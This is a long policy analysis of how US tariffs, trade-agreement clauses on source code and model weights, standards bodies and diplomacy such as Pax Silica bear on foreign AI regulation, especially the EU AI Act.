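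Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, warned that European companies might lose access to the American market over a proposed EU law on space debris and satellite security.

In November 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the most explicit offer of tariff relief in exchange for regulatory changes. The United States was charging 50 per cent on European steel and aluminium when he and Greer met the EU's trade ministers in Brussels on 24 November. Lutnick told Bloomberg Television that if the EU rolled back its technology rules, "we will come up with a cool steel and aluminum deal" (Bloomberg, *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs*, 2025).

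According to Eunews (2025), the Americans complained at the meeting about the DMA "and similar regulations", whose thresholds caught almost only American companies. The complaint did not include the AI Act. But the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, attended, and the week before she had presented the Digital Omnibus, which included changes to the AI Act. Eunews described the package as already a gesture to American multinationals. That does not show that American pressure shaped it, but negotiators were discussing steel while the EU was rewriting its AI law.

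The Commission refused the exchange the same day. Its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, said in Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025) that the digital rulebook was "not up for negotiation". Trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič refused again in mid-December, pointing out that the EU had adopted the rules democratically.

On 16 December USTR replied on social media, accusing the EU and its members of "discriminatory and harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines, and directives" against American service companies. It named European firms that had prospered in the American market. TechRadar's *EU gears up for even more tough tech enforcement in 2026* lists Accenture, Capgemini, DHL, Mistral, SAP, Siemens and Spotify among them. USTR warned that American law allowed "fees or restrictions on foreign services", according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate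 against EU firms over digital tax*, which reports that a Section 301 case was in preparation.

USTR named no AI law, but the list includes Mistral, a European competitor of OpenAI. If Washington restricted Mistral's services, it would harm an AI company over disputes about app stores and digital taxes.

### After the Supreme Court ruling

Until early 2026, Trump could back such threats with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law he had used to impose tariffs immediately and without an investigation. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the law does not authorise tariffs. Trump replaced the tariffs he had imposed under it with a 10 per cent tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act, which caps such tariffs at 15 per cent and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them. The law firm Thompson Hine (2026) reported that, after the ruling, USTR announced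 a plan for Section 301 cases to take over when the 150 days ended.

The ruling made new threats slower to carry out, because a tariff targeting European digital rules now needed another legal basis, most obviously a Section 301 case. It did not affect the steel and aluminium tariffs, which rest on the national security provisions in Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. The administration therefore kept the tariffs that Lutnick had offered to trade for changes in technology rules.

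In April 2026 Greer said that Washington was discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever". ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), which quotes him, recommended preparing a Section 301 case against the DMA for use if the talks failed. Šefčovič also wanted a dialogue, but told Euronews (2026) that the EU could not "give anything that concerns our legislation". That left little to negotiate except how strictly the Commission enforced the laws.

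In June, Trump returned to digital taxes with two tariff threats that concerned taxes alone. In the middle of the month, before a G7 summit in France, he threatened a 100 per cent tariff on French wine and champagne unless France dropped its digital tax. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reports that later in June he extended the threat to every EU country planning such a tax.

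In July, American lawmakers wrote to Trump urging him to open a formal Section 301 case against the DMA and the DSA (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Two days after reports of the letter appeared, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA for favouring its own services in search results and restricting app developers. Greer complained that the EU's fines on Google now added up to more than 2 per cent of the EU budget, more than many member states contribute.

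The next day, 24 July, Trump announced an immediate Section 301 investigation. *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026) quotes him predicting "a substantial TARIFF" and promising that the fines would be "entirely reversed". Section 301 does not let him reverse an EU fine, but he can use trade measures such as tariffs to press the EU to withdraw it. To open a case, USTR has to publish a notice and ask the EU for consultations, so Trump's social media post did not open one. It is unclear whether a formal notice followed.

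This episode is a better guide to the AI Act's future than the earlier threats, although it concerned a platform law. The fine on Google was about one and a half times the maximum AI Act fine for a model developer with a turnover of €20 billion. The Commission gained the power to fine model developers under the Act nine days after Trump's announcement. A large fine on an American AI company would probably draw a similar reaction, even though Washington's tariff threats have not so far targeted the AI Act.

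CNA's *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026) reports that the United States urged the EU on 14 August to ease its supply-chain laws, which make large companies responsible for environmental damage and human rights abuses by their suppliers. The request did not concern AI rules. It drew on another part of the 2025 joint statement, in which the EU had promised to try to keep its supply-chain laws from unduly restricting transatlantic trade. The EU had already narrowed the laws' scope, but Washington said this did not go far enough, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026).

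The pressure continued in the autumn on several fronts:

- In early October the United States began examining the EU's carbon border tax, a charge on imports whose production causes high emissions, as a possible trade barrier (Euronews' *US probes EU carbon border tax over potential trade barriers* (2026)).
- Later that month Penfrat (2026), a European digital-rights campaigner, shared a POLITICO report that Washington had renewed its warning on steel. It would not lower the tariffs unless the EU softened its enforcement of the DMA.
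- On 25 November Greer found that 14 economies, including the EU, had unfairly built up too much manufacturing capacity. He proposed a 15 per cent tariff on EU goods.

The November finding is the most advanced of these measures. USTR (2026) based it on "structural excess capacity" in manufacturing, not on anything to do with digital law. The proposed rate matches the ceiling in the July 2025 deal, so for the EU it would largely restore the tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down. *特朗普政府再挥舞301关税大棒* (冯, 2026) reports that Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, called the finding absurd and accused Trump of circumventing the court. USTR will take comments until 5 January 2027 and hold a hearing on 25 January, so the tariff may not start until February or March.

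Once it is in place, though, the United States could use it as another bargaining chip. The steel tariffs were also unrelated to technology until Lutnick offered to lower them in return for changes to technology rules.

### The EU's anti-coercion instrument

The EU has had a law called the anti-coercion instrument since December 2023. It applies when another country uses or threatens a trade or investment measure to make the EU or one of its members adopt, change or drop a policy.

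The European Commission first examines the case, which normally takes up to four months. National governments then have eight to ten weeks to decide whether coercion exists. They decide by qualified majority, meaning at least 55 per cent of member states with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, so no single country has a veto. If they find coercion, the EU asks the other country to stop and tries to negotiate. If that fails, the Commission can prepare countermeasures, and the member states vote again on those.

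Besides tariffs on goods, the EU's countermeasures could include restricting services, excluding companies from public contracts, limiting investment or suspending some intellectual property rights. Restrictions on services would matter against the United States because it sells Europe more services than it buys. American cloud and software companies would be obvious targets, but their European customers, including AI start-ups that rent American computing power, would also suffer.

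Trump's August 2025 threat fits the legal definition closely, because he demanded that countries remove digital rules and named the penalty for refusing. Lutnick's offer is a harder case, because Washington could reply that it imposed the steel tariffs for national security reasons and that trading a lower tariff for a concession is ordinary bargaining. But the offer still made lower tariffs depend on a change in European law, which is the kind of interference the instrument was designed to stop.

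The larger obstacles are practical. The process would take about a year if every stage took its full time, compared with 134 days for the forced-labour tariffs. Members that export a lot of steel or wine might hesitate to vote for measures that could bring higher American duties, and all members rely on American chips. In the disputes described here, European officials responded with refusals and offers to talk, but made no finding of coercion.

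Velliet argues that Europe should hold firm on its rules, because concessions would damage its credibility and encourage further instability. The dispute over supply-chain laws offers some support for this, because the EU cut those laws back, mainly under pressure from business, and Washington asked for more cuts. The trade analyst Lowe (2026), in *Notes from Washington (and other trade-related irritations)*, expects more threats and duties for the rest of Trump's term, and thinks the EU is especially likely to face them when it talks about taxing American technology firms. Congress may push back. The Democratic senator Ron Wyden, who takes over the Senate Finance Committee in 2027, has promised to use every available means to end what he calls tariff chaos. But lifting the tariffs by law would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

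## How can trade agreements and technical standards limit AI rules?

Tariffs punish a country for a rule it already has or is planning, while a trade agreement can prevent the rule, sometimes through terms written years before anyone thought of applying them to AI. Technical standards affect a law after it passes. If the law requires an AI system to be "robust", for example, the engineers who write a standard may decide how robust the system must be.

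### The source-code clause

Source code is a program as programmers write it. Since 2018, several trade agreements have barred governments from demanding it from foreign companies as a condition of doing business. The best-known example is Article 19.16 of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), published in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*. No member may require access to source code owned by a person of another member as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The ban also covers "an algorithm expressed in that source code", with an algorithm defined as a sequence of steps taken to solve a problem or obtain a result.

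The article has an exception for regulators and courts, which may order a company to preserve its code and make it available for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", as long as there are safeguards against leaks.

Governments justify the clause as a defence against forced technology transfer, in which a country makes foreign companies reveal valuable code to officials or local partners before they can enter its market. China is the country usually accused of this. But *Algorithms Off-limits?* (Irion, 2022), a legal study from the University of Amsterdam, points out that the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States also put the clause in agreements with one another, though none of them faces that accusation. They treat it as a model text and hope that its spread will help them in later negotiations. The EU's versions do not mention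 algorithms, but the EU has promoted the clause about as actively as the United States has.

In 2019 the first Trump administration proposed a similar ban for the World Trade Organization's planned rules on electronic commerce. The Biden administration withdrew this proposal and others on cross-border data in October 2023. Trade Representative Katherine Tai wanted to give Congress room to regulate large technology companies, according to the Reuters report *US drops digital trade demands at WTO* (Lawder, 2023). Her office (USTR) said that many countries, including the United States, were re-examining their approach to source code, and that trade rules might "prejudice or hinder" those debates.

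Business groups and some lawmakers objected that the decision would put American companies at a disadvantage. *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, stressed that Congress had approved the abandoned objectives by large majorities, including 385 to 41 in the House. The withdrawal applied only to the WTO talks and left the USMCA clause in place. Still, the US government had accepted that banning governments from demanding source code could hinder technology regulation.

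### The agreements signed since 2025

The second Trump administration has again included the clause in its "agreements on reciprocal trade", in which partners accept American demands on trade barriers and the United States sets a revised tariff on their goods. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026) compares ten of them, with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan. All ten contain a source-code ban with an exception for specific investigations. A signed agreement takes effect only after both sides have completed their domestic procedures and notified each other.

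The new Indonesian ban is broader than the one in the USMCA. It covers any "particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge", according to the text in the World Trade Institute's *Indonesia* (2026). It also binds only Indonesia, whereas the USMCA clause binds all three members. The United States could therefore require Indonesian developers to hand over their code without breaking this article, but Indonesia could not require the same of American developers.

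Malaysia obtained the widest exceptions. Under the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (American Presidency Project, 2025), the Malaysian government may still require access to software used in critical infrastructure and order code changes needed to comply with its laws. The ban also does not cover government purchasing or prudential rules for finance.

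All ten partners also promised, in slightly different words, not to discriminate against American digital services or products. IELP Blog's *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* (2026) points out that the agreements do not make clear whether a law must be intended to harm American companies or need only affect them most, or whether a legitimate purpose would excuse it. This matters for any AI law that regulates models by their computing power, because most developers of the largest models are American. Malaysia secured a footnote confirming its "right to regulate in the public interest", but according to the blog, the footnote probably adds little.

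Several agreements also restrict digital deals with other countries. Malaysia and Cambodia must consult Washington before signing one with a country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". Malay Mail's *‘Not mandatory, just consultation’* (2025) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said the clause did not require American approval. Guatemala accepted a stricter clause that lets the United States end the agreement and restore its earlier tariff if Guatemala signs a digital deal with "certain countries". According to IELP Blog, such clauses are mainly about China, and the Supreme Court has since struck down the tariffs that Washington threatened to restore.

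The agreements do not send disputes to an independent tribunal. A government that believes its partner has broken the agreement should seek consultations "when practicable" and may then act under its own law. Most of the agreements also confirm that either side may impose tariffs for other reasons, such as unfair trade practices. A small exporting country therefore has to consider how the US government will interpret a clause, even if the country's own lawyers are confident that it means something else.

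The main texts of the Malaysian and Indonesian agreements do not mention AI. The United States put its AI language in separate "Technology Prosperity Deals" with Japan, South Korea and the UK. These deals include passages on advancing "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", according to *Is US Pressure Against Foreign Digital Policy Working?* (Giardini, 2025), an analysis for the monitoring service Global Trade Alert. That phrase is too vague to rule out any particular law. The source-code clause is a more serious constraint, although it was not written specifically about AI models.

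### A regulator asks for a model's weights

Suppose a government wants to check every frontier model before an American developer releases it in the country. The developer must first give the regulator the code that trains and runs the model, the results of the developer's own safety tests, and the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers set during training that determine its answers.

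This requirement is clearly a condition for selling or using the software, so the USMCA clause applies to anything that counts as source code, including the training code. The regulator can probably still demand a report on how the model behaved in tests, because the report is not a program.

The weights are harder to classify. Irion cites a definition of source code as "a program in a source language", but argues that the term's ordinary meaning does not clearly exclude machine-generated code or machine-learning algorithms. A developer could therefore argue that weights are the form an algorithm takes in modern AI. The regulator could reply that nobody wrote the weights in a programming language, and that the clause protects an algorithm only when it is expressed in source code. The regulator's reading is closer to the wording, but no case law settles the question. *AI Governance and the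 Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024), a paper by scholars advising the UK on its trade policy, finds similar uncertainty over training data, algorithms and the interfaces through which other programs reach a model.

The developer's case is stronger under the newer agreements because weights are very likely "proprietary knowledge", and unpublished test results may be too. The exception for investigations still mentions only source code and algorithms expressed in it, though a sympathetic interpreter might extend it to weights.

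| What the regulator demands before release | USMCA, Article 19.16 | Newer agreements, such as Indonesia's |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Forbidden unless an exception applies | Forbidden unless an exception applies |
| Weights | Disputed | Probably forbidden; the investigation exception does not mention them |
| Internal test results | Probably allowed | Possibly forbidden; the investigation exception does not mention them |

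The regulator needs the exception to see the training code. Public Citizen (2025) argues that the exception applies only once a specific investigation has begun, and so only after someone has documented harm. The group adds that a regulator may struggle to justify an investigation without first seeing the code. A government could answer that "inspection" and "examination" are ordinary words for checks that involve no suspicion of wrongdoing, and that examining one named model before its release is specific enough. It would have a harder time defending a rule that made every developer file its code in advance.

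According to a Brookings paper on foundation models (2023), digital trade commitments are less of a concern because their exceptions leave governments room to pursue legitimate aims such as consumer protection and privacy. A country that cannot use the exception within the clause can turn to the agreement's general exceptions. As Irion explains, trade agreements normally let governments justify a breach on grounds of public interest or security. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would be a good candidate for the security exception. But the government would then be defending a breach, which is a weaker position than having a clear right to inspect.

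The exception provides for making code available to a public authority, but regulators may want private auditors to do the work. Jones and colleagues argue that the exception fits poorly with pre-release audits, which may involve companies, researchers and other outsiders. Auditors may need to see a model's weights and internal calculations to assess it thoroughly. Without a legal right to that access, they typically rely on "black-box" tests, in which they see only what the model produces. A poor black-box audit can lead people to trust a system when they shouldn't.

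The regulator could avoid much of the problem by allowing the release and reserving the power to inspect the model later. But it would then lose the main advantage of pre-deployment testing, the chance to find a dangerous capability before the public can use it. If the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, the regulator cannot get them back after a later inspection.

The clause applies only when a government requires access, so it does not affect the tests that AI safety institutes now carry out with developers' consent. It would matter if a country that had signed such an agreement tried to make the tests compulsory. Jones and colleagues think governments will need to do so, and cite the UK's experience with voluntary access as evidence.

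The EU has made no source-code commitment of this kind to the United States. The European Commission can already fine a developer that refuses to give it access to a model for an evaluation. Draft procedural rules from March 2026 would let the Commission inspect source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, according to *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

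But the EU has made the promise to others, and this has reportedly already weakened its AI rules. *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes* reports on internal Commission documents that Irion obtained through a freedom of information request. They showed that the EU had restricted public authorities' and outside auditors' access to AI source code because of a digital trade agreement. *Digital Trade Rulez*, from the trade newsletter Most Favoured Nation, cites the source-code article in the EU-UK trade agreement as an example of digital trade rules "actually doing something". So the clause has affected Europe without any American threat, through agreements that European negotiators wanted.

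The United States, Canada and Mexico could still clarify the USMCA, which is under review. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* speculates that they might add an interpretation or side letter on source code and model weights. Such a letter could protect pre-release inspections or forbid them.

### Technical barriers to trade

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade applies to product rules, standards and testing procedures. A government may regulate for legitimate reasons such as safety, but must not discriminate or restrict trade more than necessary. It should normally base its rules on international standards where suitable ones exist. It must also notify other members of significant draft rules that depart from those standards, and give them time to comment.

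WTO members can question each other's rules in the agreement's committee. This can embarrass a government or persuade it to amend a draft, but the committee cannot strike down a law. That would take a formal dispute, and no WTO panel has ruled on the AI Act. If one did, the losing side could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has too few members to hear cases.

The agreement covers goods, including lifts and toys that contain AI. A chatbot that people use over the internet looks more like a service, which a different WTO treaty covers. The AI Act's rules for frontier models are therefore less exposed to a challenge under the agreement than its rules for AI in machinery.

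Washington's new bilateral agreements go further than the WTO's. Malaysia, Indonesia and several other countries must admit American goods that meet American or international standards "without additional conformity assessment requirements", meaning no further testing or certification. Indonesia must also accept clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration as sufficient evidence that an American-made medical device meets Indonesia's requirements for sale.

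Indonesia might later want an extra test for AI diagnostic devices, to check that they work as well on Indonesian patients as on the Americans whose data trained them. A manufacturer could then argue that its American clearance was enough. CCIA considers these provisions particularly relevant to AI-enabled technology and welcomes them because repeated tests and local certificates can delay products. It is right about duplicate tests, but the Indonesian test would look for a problem that the American one might have missed.

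El Salvador's agreement also settles an old dispute over which standards count as international. El Salvador cannot reject a standard on the grounds that the organisation behind it is based in a particular place, is private, or isn't controlled by governments and national delegations. This helps American standards bodies, many of which are private organisations with members from around the world.

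### How a European standard acquires legal force

The AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. For example, software that ranks job applicants must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, to write standards that supply the detail. Their experts draft each standard, the national bodies vote on it, and the Commission decides whether to publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

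Publication makes the technical standard a harmonised standard. A company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method, but then it has to show that its method satisfies the law, which is usually slower and riskier. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction*, a case about building materials, that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body writes it.

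The people who write these standards therefore have some of a legislator's influence. Many work for companies that will have to comply, including European branches of American firms. CEN and CENELEC can also adopt standards from ISO and IEC, the global bodies in which national organisations vote. The American member of ISO is a private non-profit. Jones and colleagues expect AI regulation to rely heavily on standards from both the European and global bodies.

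Adopting a global standard saves work, but it can change what a law requires. ISO's general guidance on risk management defines risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives", and in practice these are usually the objectives of the organisation using the guidance. The AI Act addresses risks to other people's health, safety and rights. A recruitment company could manage the risks to its own business well while its software rejected qualified applicants. If a European standard copied the ISO approach, it would weaken the Act without changing its text. The Commission can prevent this by refusing to list the standard and, in some circumstances, by writing its own specifications.

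Slow work on standards can also delay a law. The EU cited late standards as one reason for postponing its rules for high-risk AI systems. Companies that dislike a requirement may therefore benefit from a long technical dispute even if they lose it, although slow progress alone is not evidence of obstruction.

### American and Chinese approaches

The US government prefers voluntary, industry-led standards. Companies and other interested parties write them, federal agencies contribute expertise, and nobody has to comply unless a law or contract requires it. The main federal contributor on AI is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. In 2025 it began a pilot project to write "zero drafts", preliminary texts on subjects such as how to document and test AI systems. NIST collects public comments on these texts and then offers the drafts to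 standards bodies as a starting point. Committees often keep much of the first text they receive, so the drafts give the United States influence over a standard's content, though no power to impose it.

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in a Brookings briefing, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, that a June 2026 executive order on frontier models gave NIST only a consultative role, with the Treasury and two security agencies leading the work. If the most useful experience with new models builds up in security agencies, less of it may reach public standards.

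A voluntary system also affects which standards get written first. Companies benefit when their products work together, and they are already standardising how AI models connect to outside tools and how AI agents communicate with each other. They have less reason to hurry over a standard that defines when a model is too dangerous to release, because it would mainly delay their products.

China has put more effort into the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency whose members are governments, though companies also take part in its technical work. The White House has complained of Chinese influence on surveillance standards, and the rivalry now extends to testing AI models. In July 2026, the ITU's annual AI summit in Geneva included a workshop on the agency's work on benchmarks, the sets of tasks that developers and testers use to compare models. Tanner and colleagues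 report that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, launched an initiative there inviting organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation and benchmarking resources.

That initiative invites cooperation but does not require any country to use a Chinese test. It could still appeal to countries that have no testing laboratory. A benchmark's developers decide which dangers it measures, so a country that adopts one also adopts some of their priorities. Brookings (2025) called for wider access to global standards bodies, especially for low- and middle-income countries. If these countries struggle to take part in the private bodies that Washington prefers, they have more reason to turn to the ITU.

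The 2025 AI Action Plan called for promoting the American approach in international bodies. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, took this as a sign that the administration saw value in working with partners. This view is compatible with the White House's later rejection of "global governance", because a government can help write common standards while opposing any international authority that would enforce them.

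### The standards offer to the G7

On 17 June 2026, the heads of several AI companies had lunch with the G7 leaders in Évian, France. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed "a U.S.-led standards body" that would cooperate closely with other democracies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". According to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), which relays a CNBC report citing an unnamed source, Amodei wanted countries to cooperate, without China, on access to frontier models and the chip trade. He also asked countries to work together against the use of AI in cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

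Common standards would let a developer prepare one set of tests for several markets, and the saving would matter most to small companies. They could also spread good safety practice to countries without AI laws, because a company that builds a safeguard to meet a common standard will often keep it in every market. *G7 France*, a publication for the summit, points out that there are no agreed international standards for testing the safety of AI agents before release, and recommends that G7 countries accept each other's assessments of high-risk agents. Some trade agreements already include commitments to cooperate on AI in areas such as standards and mutual recognition; Brookings cites the New Zealand-UK agreement and the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement.

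Mutual recognition can also weaken protection. If one country tests models thoroughly and another barely tests them, developers will prefer the easier test, and the stricter country will be committed to accepting the result. A voluntary standard could have a similar effect if the EU came under pressure to treat it as equivalent to the AI Act. The technical methods would stay the same, but companies might no longer be fined for ignoring them.

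In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues that governments should accept the companies' proposal if the results are enforceable and governments and civil society take part. He thinks the companies mainly want to avoid different rules in each country, which he considers a legitimate concern. But he argues that if the new body handled only technical questions, it would solve the companies' problem while letting governments "appear to be doing something".

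Wheeler points to two precedents from finance. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and can blacklist countries that fail to meet them, which damages their access to financial markets. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel III standards set how much capital banks had to hold, and national regulators enforced them. In both cases, the international body needed governments willing to penalise those who didn't comply. The EU has a regulator that could do this for AI, but the US government opposes the kind of general AI law that would create one in the US.

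Most of Wheeler's examples concern competition, such as giving smaller developers access to computing power. An enforceable standard of that kind could help start-ups a lot without settling how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Governments that want the new body to improve safety would have to include safety in its mandate.

The G7 leaders took up the idea of common rules for one subject, protecting children online. Tanner and colleagues report that the leaders' call for a safer digital space for minors supported a move from isolated national regulations towards a "harmonized, interoperable framework among advanced economies". The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's initiative on advanced AI, even though the group had updated the initiative's reporting framework the month before.

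## How does American diplomacy work against AI regulation abroad?

Since 2025, American diplomats have used pressure and incentives to oppose foreign digital rules. They have urged European officials to suspend, repeal or weaken particular laws, and the State Department has barred five Europeans from the United States. Most of this pressure has concerned online speech. Diplomats have also offered American AI systems, investment and membership of a new group of countries to governments that favour light regulation, and most of these offers concern AI.

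### Pressure on European officials

The April 2025 letter to the European Commission about the draft code of practice is the clearest case of American diplomats opposing an AI safety rule. The letter objected to the AI Act as a whole as well as to the code, according to Bloomberg's account, carried in The Star as *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*.

The most far-reaching request was to pause implementation of the entire Act. Bloomberg reported this based on one unnamed source, and the journalist Luca Bertuzzi separately reported the same request, which makes the claim more credible. The Commission did not grant the request, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025.

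The national governments that received the letter matter because the Commission cannot change the AI Act alone. It can propose an amendment, but the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers vote, must both approve it. An American embassy that persuades an Italian or Polish minister may therefore gain a vote in the Council.

Washington used the same route against the Digital Services Act (DSA). In an August 2025 cable reported by Reuters, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats in Europe to build support for repealing or amending the law. He wanted them to talk to governments and regulators about its effects on free expression and its costs for American companies. This instruction concerned online speech, not AI safety.

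A second cable, in February 2026, was more relevant to AI. Reuters reported that Rubio told diplomats to oppose foreign laws restricting how American technology companies handle other countries' data, partly because such laws could limit AI and cloud services. A law that keeps medical records inside a country can stop a hospital from using an American chatbot, but it has little to do with whether the developer has tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

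The entry bans of December 2025 were also about online speech. They covered Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner; Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index; and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse. Rubio accused the five of leading efforts to make American platforms suppress American opinions. Breton had championed the AI Act, but the State Department objected to his part in the Digital Services Act.

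The visa ban on Breton could still matter for AI because Washington punished a former official for decisions he made in office. Officials at the AI Office, which can now fine American developers, might reasonably wonder whether they could face the same treatment. There is no sign that this concern has affected any of their decisions. If it did, the EU would have trouble responding with its anti-coercion instrument, which covers trade and investment measures rather than visas.

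### Exports and technology deals

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program, which the Department of Commerce runs. Groups of companies propose packages of AI technology for particular countries or regions. Each package includes chips and data-centre equipment, AI models, cybersecurity, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The department chooses which packages to support, and other agencies can offer loans, guarantees and technical assistance.

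The order makes the Secretary of State responsible for helping partner countries develop "pro-innovation" rules on AI and data, and for studying foreign regulations that put American products at a disadvantage. It also states that other countries should adopt American standards and governance models along with the technology. Buyers don't have to repeal their AI laws, so a country with a strict law could still buy a package, but it could expect American diplomats to treat the law as an obstacle.

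At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the American delegation presented these exports as a way for countries to become more independent. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the offer as "cutting-edge and sovereign AI technologies" for allies. A country that runs an American model in its own data centre gains some control because it can keep its data at home and apply its own laws. But it still depends on American companies for new chips and models, and on the US government's permission to buy them. In June 2026, the Department of Commerce forced Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two latest models, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

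The United States made more specific offers in its Technology Prosperity Deals, which it signed with Britain in September 2025 and with Japan and South Korea in October. These are non-binding memorandums on research and investment in AI and other advanced technologies. The *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mentions the Japanese memorandum alongside others on critical minerals and shipbuilding.

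The deals promote both light regulation and joint safety research. They contain vague passages on "pro-innovation" AI policy, and they provide for cooperation between CAISI and each partner's AI safety institute, including work on measuring what advanced models can do.

The British deal also showed that an offer can soon become a means of pressure. In December 2025, three months after the signing, the Financial Times reported that the United States had suspended the deal because Britain was slow to remove other trade barriers, such as its food standards. The deal was non-binding and gave neither side a right to its benefits, so Britain had little recourse.

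### Pax Silica

On 12 December 2025 the United States signed the Pax Silica Declaration with Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The declaration founded a group for cooperation on AI supply chains. The Korea Times (2025) described the aim as a "trusted" supply chain for AI, critical minerals and other goods, as Washington was trying to counter China's influence in these fields.

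The Pax Silica declaration uses "artificial intelligence" seven times and "semiconductors" once (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), although the group's name suggests a focus on silicon chips. The Carnegie Endowment sees the group as the public face of the American effort to promote US technology abroad. In the opening text, which the Lithuanian government has published, the signatories predict growth throughout the AI supply chain and call trustworthy systems "essential to safeguarding our mutual security and prosperity".

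According to *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026), members gain access to shared investment opportunities, and Washington encourages them to start joint projects and coordinate their export controls. Their duties are less clear. When journalists asked in December what signatories would have to do, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state in charge of the group, mentioned information sharing but gave few other details. Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* reports this exchange and quotes an analyst who called the initiative "a largely symbolic gesture".

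The group has nonetheless grown quickly, to about two dozen members, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands. Nine of them joined around its second summit, in Washington in June 2026, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

After that summit, Bean wrote in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, an assessment for the think tank ORF America, that the group had produced few tangible results. These included a training initiative with Stanford University and a pilot project, Pax Pass, to speed shipments of AI-related goods through Panama. Bean defends Pax Silica as the best available group for securing AI supply chains, because not even the United States can do it alone. But he warns that it will lose its purpose if partners see no clear benefits, and he wants concrete investments by its first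 anniversary in December 2026.

The Philippines' plan for an industrial zone for AI and advanced manufacturing at New Clark City, north of Manila, led to a dispute about whose laws would apply there. In May 2026 Joshua Bingcang, who heads the Philippine agency responsible for the site, said that the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for American personnel to have diplomatic immunity, and that his government had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said that the United States only wanted legal certainty for investors. If Bingcang's account is right, the United States asked a partner for far more than light regulation.

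Pax Silica also creates compliance work. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, designed a system to meet the group's demands. The system would continuously track where advanced American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. A developer could find this monitoring as burdensome as some duties under the AI Act, but it is meant to keep chips from unauthorised users, not to make AI models safer.

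### The AI Opportunity statement

At the June summit, Washington also presented a text about AI regulation itself, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* gives the full wording, which fits on about a page. It contains three priorities:

- **Regulation.** The signatories support policies that "advance technological innovation and promote investment". They aim to champion "a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies and others can test, deploy and expand "secure and trusted" AI.
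- **Supply chains.** They plan to cooperate on energy, critical minerals, skilled labour and semiconductors, and will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack".
- **Private industry.** They seek to make it easier for venture capital to cross borders, and intend to support partnerships on data centres, computing power and AI models, both open and closed.

The signatories state only intentions, using the verbs "aim", "plan", "seek", "endeavor" and "intend". They accept no deadline, reporting duty or procedure for handling breaches. The text does not define "pro-growth" or mention the AI Act or any other law. It also does not mention safety or risk, though "secure and trusted" could cover both.

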